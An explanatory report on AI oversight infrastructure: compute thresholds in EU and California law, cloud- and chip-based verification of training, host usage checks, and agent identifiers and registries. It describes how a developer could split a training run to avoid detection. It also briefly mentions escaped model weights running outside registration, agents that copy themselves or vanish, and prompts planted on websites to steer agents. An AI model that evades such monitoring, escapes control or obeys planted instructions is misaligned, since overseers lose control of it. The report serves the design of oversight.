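The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them and expects to update them as the technology changes.

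The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. The bill has no list of exclusions like the Commission's, so a developer might reach different totals for the same model in California and the EU.

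California has no one-third rule either. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a frontier model. This appears to exclude a clinic that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. Some of the law's duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

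### Splitting a training run between companies

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations without attracting attention. It rents machines from three cloud companies in turn, uses 4 × 10^24 operations at each, and moves the partly trained weights from one to the next. At 50% utilisation, each company would see a customer using about 3,000 H100s for a month. That is a large order, but no company could tell from its own records that the run had passed 10^25 operations.

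The developer could also train at all three companies at once. Each group of chips would train its own copy of the model, and the developer would periodically combine the copies. This is harder to manage because the groups have to exchange large files, but researchers have developed methods that make these exchanges less frequent.

The developer's legal duties depend on the run's total compute, so splitting the run across providers doesn't change them. Splitting only removes an outside check on whether the developer is telling the truth.

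Counting compute may be more complicated if the developer also splits the work between its own subsidiaries. California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person" has used. If one subsidiary used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another used 5 × 10^25 to improve it, the model would have taken more than 10^26, but neither subsidiary would have used that much. A court might have to decide whether either was a frontier developer.

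One remedy is to lower the threshold for reports from cloud companies. If they reported every customer that used more than 10^24 operations, the developer would need to split its run across at least twelve companies to hide it. But the regulator would still have to recognise which reports belonged to the same model.

Digests could help with this. Each company would report a digest of the weights taken when its part began and another taken when its part ended.

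| Part | Cloud company | Weights at the start | Weights at the end | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Random values | Digest P1 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 2 | Second | Digest P1 | Digest P2 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3 | Third | Digest P2 | Digest P3, the finished model | 4 × 10^24 |

The regulator can start from the finished model and work backwards. If the second company's report is missing, the regulator can't tell where the weights with digest P2 came from, and so knows to look for another part of the work. If two reports have the same digests and dates, they probably describe the same work.

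This scheme is inferred from how manifests work, and nobody appears to have tested it. Its main weakness is that cloud companies usually can't see their customers' weights, so the digests would have to come from the developer, who might invent them, or from attested software that hashes the weights as it loads and saves them.

### What cloud companies can check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines how cloud companies could help regulators keep track of advanced AI. Its assessment draws on interviews, public information and the privacy policies of a sample of large and small companies. It finds that cloud companies could feasibly estimate the compute used by large training and inference jobs, mostly from data they already collect.

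| Data | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and payment details | Yes | Often |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
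| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

The billing data supplies three of the four numbers in the hardware formula: the number of chips, the time and the peak speed. The fourth, utilisation, requires measurements from the chips. A company without those measurements can still report the upper limit.

Cloud companies can probably tell large-scale training from inference without looking at the customer's files, but they can't tell which model the customer is training. This makes it hard to total the compute used for each model. The study suggests that trusted execution environments could let customers prove facts such as which model they are training without revealing anything else.

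Cloud companies should also know who their largest customers are. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that they check the identity of customers who want large amounts of compute, much as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers this feasible because few customers need enough hardware to train a frontier model. It suggests using the checks that banks make on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning a report on who ultimately owns a company. If someone compares the results, such checks could reveal that customers at three cloud companies belong to the same developer.

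Cloud companies could also act on what they find, for example by refusing to start a large training run until the developer shows that it has notified the government. They can close an account much more easily than they can block a particular model, because they would have to recognise the model first.

These proposals have a weaker legal basis in the United States than they did when the study appeared. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In early 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal itself isn't binding, so a cloud company should check whether a final rule exists before designing a system around it. California's law remains in force, but its duties apply to developers.

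Reports from cloud companies also do little to check a developer that owns its data centres, because the developer would be reporting its own compute use.

### Checking training from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system that doesn't rely on the data centre's owner. It is meant to give governments confidence that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips to break agreed rules on training.

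1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the weights in the snapshot.
3. Governments track the sale of chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

Snapshots can be rare and still detect a large run, because it uses so many chips. Suppose each chip has a one in 10,000 chance of saving a snapshot on any given day. The split run in the earlier example uses 3,000 chips for three months, or about 270,000 chip-days, so it would leave about 27 snapshots. The clinic's fine-tuning would take about ten chip-days and have a 0.1% chance of leaving one. Splitting the run wouldn't help the developer hide it, because the number of snapshots depends on total chip-days, not on who owns the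 chips.

The inspector would still have to connect the snapshots. Their digests would all differ, because the weights change throughout training and each chip may hold only part of a large model. The developer's records would have to show where each snapshot fits into the run.

This is the most difficult step. It requires a new version of *proof of learning*, a problem Jia and colleagues described in 2021, in which a developer must prove that a particular training process produced a given set of weights. An inspector could repeat a small part of the training and compare the results, but would have to allow for the rounding differences that also complicate checks on a model's answers. Shavit also wants the inspector to do this without exposing the developer's data and methods.

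The proposal focuses on specialised chips and excludes consumer devices. It would need the cooperation of chip makers and every country with large data centres, so it suits an international agreement better than routine accounting. Signed records from its hosts would be enough to count the clinic's usage.

### Hosts that misstate usage

A host has a reason to overstate usage to a customer who pays by the token, and may have a reason to understate it to a regulator, especially if a higher total would bring more scrutiny. A simple precaution is to require the invoice and the report to give the same usage figure and deployment identifier. If Provider B billed the clinic for 3 billion tokens but reported 1 billion, the mismatch would show that one of the figures was wrong.

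The clinic can count the visible tokens itself, because it has the requests, the answers and the tokenizer. Small differences from the host's count don't necessarily mean fraud, because the same word can sometimes be written as one token or several. For example, a model might write "Thursday" as a single token or as "Thurs" and "day". A dishonest host could bill for the longer version of every word. To prevent this, the clinic can agree in advance to pay for the number of tokens that its own tokenizer gives for the finished text.

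Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the clinic doesn't see the text. Provider B could claim that V1 wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a one-line answer. If the clinic chose the seeds, it can check such claims by asking for the full text of a random sample of answers and recomputing them with V1.

The time an answer takes provides another check. V1 normally has to read all 140 GB of its weights from memory to write each token. Eight H100s can together read about 27 TB per second, so each token takes at least about 5.2 milliseconds, and 5,000 tokens take at least about 26 seconds. If an answer of that length arrived after five seconds, the claim would be suspicious but not disproven, because some hosts use faster chips or techniques that produce several tokens at a time.

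Hardware records can expose larger exaggerations. If Provider A billed for 30 billion tokens on those eight chips in 100 hours, the chips would have had to run at about 150% of their peak speed. Before accusing Provider A, the clinic should check whether the bill includes tokens for which Provider A reused saved calculations.

The same records can also suggest that a provider served a model that needs less compute than V1. Serving 2 billion tokens with V1 took 800 chip-hours at 10% utilisation. If Provider A had used only 80 chip-hours, V1 would have needed almost 100% utilisation, which is implausible for a chat service. A model with 7 billion parameters would have needed only 10%.

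| Record | Who holds it | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | The clinic | The number of visible tokens |
| Invoices | The clinic and the host | Whether the host gave the regulator the same figure |
| Chip-hours | The host | The largest number of tokens the chips could have processed |
| Electricity use | The host and its power supplier | Whether the host left chips out of its records |
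| Attestation reports | The clinic, if the host offers them | Which version ran on a particular machine |

Most of these checks work best when someone outside the host holds one of the two records. If Provider B controls the token counts, the chip-hours and the utilisation figures, it can adjust all three until they agree. The clinic's logs limit what Provider B can claim about the clinic's usage, but they can't show how much computation Provider B used for other customers or for itself. To check the total for a data centre, a regulator would need figures from the power supplier or a chip count by its own inspectors.

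## Instances without identifiers, and the risks identifiers create

Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but they won't visit every home office. The clinic's model, quantised to 4 bits, would fit in the memory of an expensive desktop computer. Anyone who downloads V0 can run it there without a cloud company, a credential or a log. Chan and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that no intermediary can monitor an agent like this, so investigators may have to rely on reports from the people and services it deals with.

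A scheme for identifying models will also miss stolen weights. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that nobody can recall weights once they leave a provider's control. Other operators will use an ordinary hosted model without presenting an identifier. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that some agents work inside a customer's own browser or app. The service may then see only a normal logged-in customer.

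### Asking for identifiers where the stakes are high

Chan and colleagues suggest that services ask for an ID only when an AI system is about to do something with large effects, such as moving a lot of money or contacting people by phone, messaging or a crowdwork platform. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs. Other services could let in agents without IDs but limit how fast they can act. Encrypted web connections spread in a similar way. No central authority enforced them, but browsers began to warn visitors about sites that lacked them.

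Without an easy way to get an ID, people who run their own agents would have to use a hosting company or lose access to some services. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically and for free. A similar issuer could work with the software used to run models, so that an agent could request an ID by itself. Chan and colleagues leave the practical details to future work.

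Whether automatically issued agent IDs would work depends on what the issuer checks. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a website, not that the applicant is honest. An automatic issuer of agent IDs might check only that the applicant holds a private key. A service could then recognise a returning agent, but if it blocked that agent, the operator could get a new ID within seconds.

Suppose a phone company lets each agent with an ID make ten calls an hour. A scammer with 1,000 free IDs could make 10,000 calls an hour. Even if new IDs started at one call an hour, the scammer could still make 1,000. To stop this, the phone company would have to require a verified person or company behind each ID, which would make IDs slower to get and probably not free.

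Instance IDs would work best on malfunctioning agents and careless operators, since neither is trying to hide. They could also help catch scammers who use hosted models, if the hosts attach the IDs themselves. They would do much less against someone with stolen model weights and a stolen ID.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic about stolen or escaped models. A model's weights can't run without computing power. They argue that if the law protected only contracts with registered agents, sellers of computing power would prefer registered customers, and an escaped copy would be "effectively unbanked". This would probably make it harder to run a large model in secret. But a thief who owns enough chips doesn't need a seller, and a seller who is paid in advance may not care about legal protection.

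Some of the burden would fall on people who have done nothing wrong. A service has to detect an agent before it can ask for an ID, and Chan and colleagues suggest CAPTCHAs, tests that try to tell people from software, as a stopgap. Someone who fails the test could face the same limits as an unidentified agent. Flanagan mentions people with disabilities who need an agent's help to use websites, and they could be among the first to lose access. Ordinary programs, such as one that checks the laboratory's opening hours every night, don't have IDs either.

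Services also have reasons not to ask for an ID. Arbel and colleagues point out that checks cost money, delay transactions and drive away customers who don't want to identify themselves. A service that doesn't check can also claim that it didn't know. Some services, such as platforms that host AI-generated content without asking where it came from, prefer anonymous customers. Other people affected by an AI, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car, have no chance to ask for its ID beforehand.

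Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require registration for agents that take economically significant actions, and to make businesses check that registration. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. They also describe a lighter version that would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Even this version might apply to the laboratory that deals with the clinic's agent.

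Loosemore's main safeguard is to limit the action itself, which a service can do without identifying the agent. It can use a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo mistakes. For example, the laboratory could text a patient before cancelling any blood test. That would probably have prevented N1's wrong cancellation in week three, whereas an identifier could only have helped the clinic investigate it.

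### Accounts, network addresses and court orders

Investigators can already trace much of what people do online. Chan and colleagues compare existing tracing methods with IDs in an imagined phone scam. A user starts an agent, which creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has each of them call victims. If the phone company records the sub-agents' IDs, and those IDs link to the original agent, the police can follow the links to the user.

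Without IDs, the police could ask internet providers, possibly with a warrant, to identify who had used the sub-agents' network addresses. This would work only if the phone company had recorded those addresses. Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time in this case and "not necessarily enable something that was otherwise impossible".

The time saved could still matter. If each company takes two weeks to answer the police, and each answer reveals which company to ask next, tracing the scam through three companies would take six weeks. In that time, the agents could keep calling people and old logs could disappear. If the police could identify all three companies from linked IDs at the start, they could ask them all at once.

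Network addresses and access tokens have the weaknesses described earlier, and accounts vary in how much they reveal about their holders. A bank account leads to a verified customer, but an account elsewhere may lead only to a made-up name.

However, investigators can use these methods on agents that refuse to identify themselves, and did so after the attack on Hugging Face. If the clinic's agent dealt only with the laboratory, an ordinary account there would probably be enough. A separate identifier becomes more useful when one agent deals with many services or creates other agents.

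### What an agent reveals about its user

Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify an agent. A service might want to determine who is liable for a mistake, block malicious requests, or offer agents a more efficient way to use its site. These purposes require different information, and some may not require the agent's identity.

She is especially worried about how much an agent's instructions reveal. Someone's visits to several airline websites show that they may want to travel. Their instructions to an agent might show that they need a flight that suits a medical condition, have a spending limit, and are going to a job interview they want to hide from their employer.

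A lasting identifier would let companies combine such details from different sites, even if none of them knew the user's name. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way cookies track people across the web. They add that advertisers or political groups could try to influence the agent by putting prompts where it will read them. An attacker who knew which websites a rich person's agent used could plant malicious instructions there. Such tracking is hard to avoid because, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes, the traceability that audits require also makes it possible.

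One defence is to give each service a different identifier. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) proposes this for people, because an identifier that many services share becomes a "join key" for combining their records. For an agent, the operator could compute

P = H(secret ∥ name of service)

where H is a hash function and the secret is a long random string that only the operator knows. The laboratory and a pharmacy would then see different identifiers for N1, but each would see the same one every time.

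This wouldn't be enough, because the credential described earlier also contains N1's public key and digests of its weights and configuration. The clinic fine-tuned V1 for its own use, so V1's digest would connect the two sets of records almost as well as N1's name would. If a personal agent has a unique system prompt, its configuration digest would connect its records in the same way. The agent would therefore need a separate key for each service and a way to hide the digests. Even then, the content of its requests might reveal who its user is. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) studies whether AI agents can combine anonymised traces to guess who someone is.

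Separate identifiers make investigations harder. If Provider B were running two copies of N1, the laboratory and the pharmacy could no longer discover this by comparing request numbers, because they wouldn't know they were dealing with the same agent. The clinic could match the identifiers for them, but an investigator may not want to rely on the operator under investigation.

Another defence is *selective disclosure*, in which an agent reveals only some of the facts in its credential. In a simple version, the issuer adds a different random string to each fact, hashes each fact and string together, and signs the list of hashes. To show the laboratory that it may book blood tests, for example, the agent reveals that fact and its random string. The laboratory hashes them and checks that the result is on the signed list.

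The signed list could become a join key if the agent showed the same one everywhere. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by proving that the agent has a valid credential without revealing the credential. Otsuka and colleagues note that such proofs can prevent services from connecting an agent's activities, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reports that they are still difficult to fit into existing standards and regulations. They would also leave investigators with less information. If the clinic later found a fault in V1, the laboratory couldn't search its records for V1's bookings, because it would know only that an authorised agent had made them.

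A *sealed link* keeps more of the evidence. A trusted intermediary stores the connection between an agent and its operator, and reveals it only when the law requires. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a credit card payment, where the shop learns that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. The intermediary could also store the connections between N1's identifiers at different services.

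Investigators would then have to wait for a legal order, losing some of the time that IDs could save. In an emergency, the intermediary could forward a message asking the operator to stop the agent, without telling the laboratory who the operator was. But hackers and governments would have reason to target the intermediary. Splitting the decryption key between two organisations would at least prevent either from reading the records alone.

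### Blame for a stolen identifier

Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that Google's security researchers observed a presumed attacker using AI tools to plan, build and launch a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. Agent credentials would also be an obvious target, because a thief who uses one can cast suspicion on its owner.

Suppose a million agents have identifiers. Operators misuse 1,000 of their own agents, and thieves use the identifiers of another 500. If investigators accused the owner of every identifier involved, a third of those accused would be innocent. The figures are invented, but they show that false accusations could be common even if thieves stole only one identifier in 2,000.

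Chan and colleagues worry that innocent users may not have the money or expertise to show what went wrong. The clinic could use its transparency log to show that N1 made no record of a disputed request. Someone who runs an agent at home may have only their own files, which an investigator could reasonably suspect they edited. To clear themselves, they might also have to hand over the agent's full history, including things they wanted to keep private.

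Short-lived credentials and keys in protected hardware make identifiers harder to steal. Investigators should also look for independent evidence, such as a payment record, before they accuse anyone, although this will slow them down. They can't accept every report of theft either, because a dishonest operator could lend someone an identifier and later claim it was stolen.

### Exclusion and state control

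If most services come to expect identifiers, people may have to accept the risks of using them or find that their agents can do very little. Chan and colleagues also worry that services will rank users by the information in their IDs. A service could reject many honest people because their IDs include a detail statistically associated with fraud.

Whoever runs a registry can also exclude people from it. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for a registry of agents, lists unexplained removals among the problems to prevent. It proposes measuring how often the registry rejects submissions and why, how long disputes take, and whether a few publishers dominate. Regulators should ask the operator of any large registry for these figures.

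A case from June 2026 shows how identification can affect state control. According to Biometric Update, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a reported safeguard bypass. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update blames gaps in identity systems, which is fair, since better systems would have let American users keep access. But they would also have made it easier to exclude everyone else, and a government might issue such orders more often if they didn't inconvenience its own citizens. Although this case involved identifying users rather than agents, an agent's ID could also reveal its user's nationality.

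Selective disclosure can hide nationality from a service that doesn't need it. With several independent issuers, no single one can shut an operator out, but a scammer expelled by one can go to another. Issuers could share a list of the operators they have expelled, but a mistake on that list would exclude an innocent operator everywhere.

### Where the proposals disagree

In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only "limited experimentation" with IDs. Some later legal proposals go much further, most clearly that of Arbel and colleagues, who want compulsory registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a milder proposal by Werbach, in which a basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier and a standard tier also records its function, its responsible deployer and the data it may use. The standard tier's legal protections would give operators a reason to choose it. The EU already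 requires registration for some AI systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* says most agents probably fall outside the requirement.

Proposals also differ on who should be able to read a registry. Arbel and colleagues favour a public one that lists agents' keys and what each agent may do, such as commit its owner to spending up to $10,000. The laboratory could then check an unfamiliar agent immediately, but a thief could also see which agents were worth attacking. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five existing designs, including a central public registry and Microsoft's directory for businesses. A private directory protects information about agents better but is less useful to outsiders. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each agent's key and whether its registration is valid, but show its permissions only to services that need them.

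In the dispute over whether to identify the operator or the instance, Arbel and colleagues think the law has to identify the human behind an agent, but that this isn't enough because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. Individual instances are also poor targets for legal penalties, since they can copy themselves or disappear. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. A court could take the company's money if its agents caused harm. The researchers expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because otherwise they could lose the company's assets. Nobody has tested this idea, and an investigator would still need instance identifiers to find out which of the company's agents had malfunctioned.

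The arguments for compulsory registration are mostly legal and economic, and don't yet rest on trials of identifiers. Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists where to require IDs as an open question, and warns that a poor system can be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. For example, the system that directs internet traffic doesn't verify the routes that networks announce, so when a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country in 2008, it accidentally took the site down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version.

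Limited experimentation therefore still seems right for most services. Large payments are the best candidate for a legal requirement, because banks already have to verify their customers and could ask which agent is moving the money without building a new identity system.
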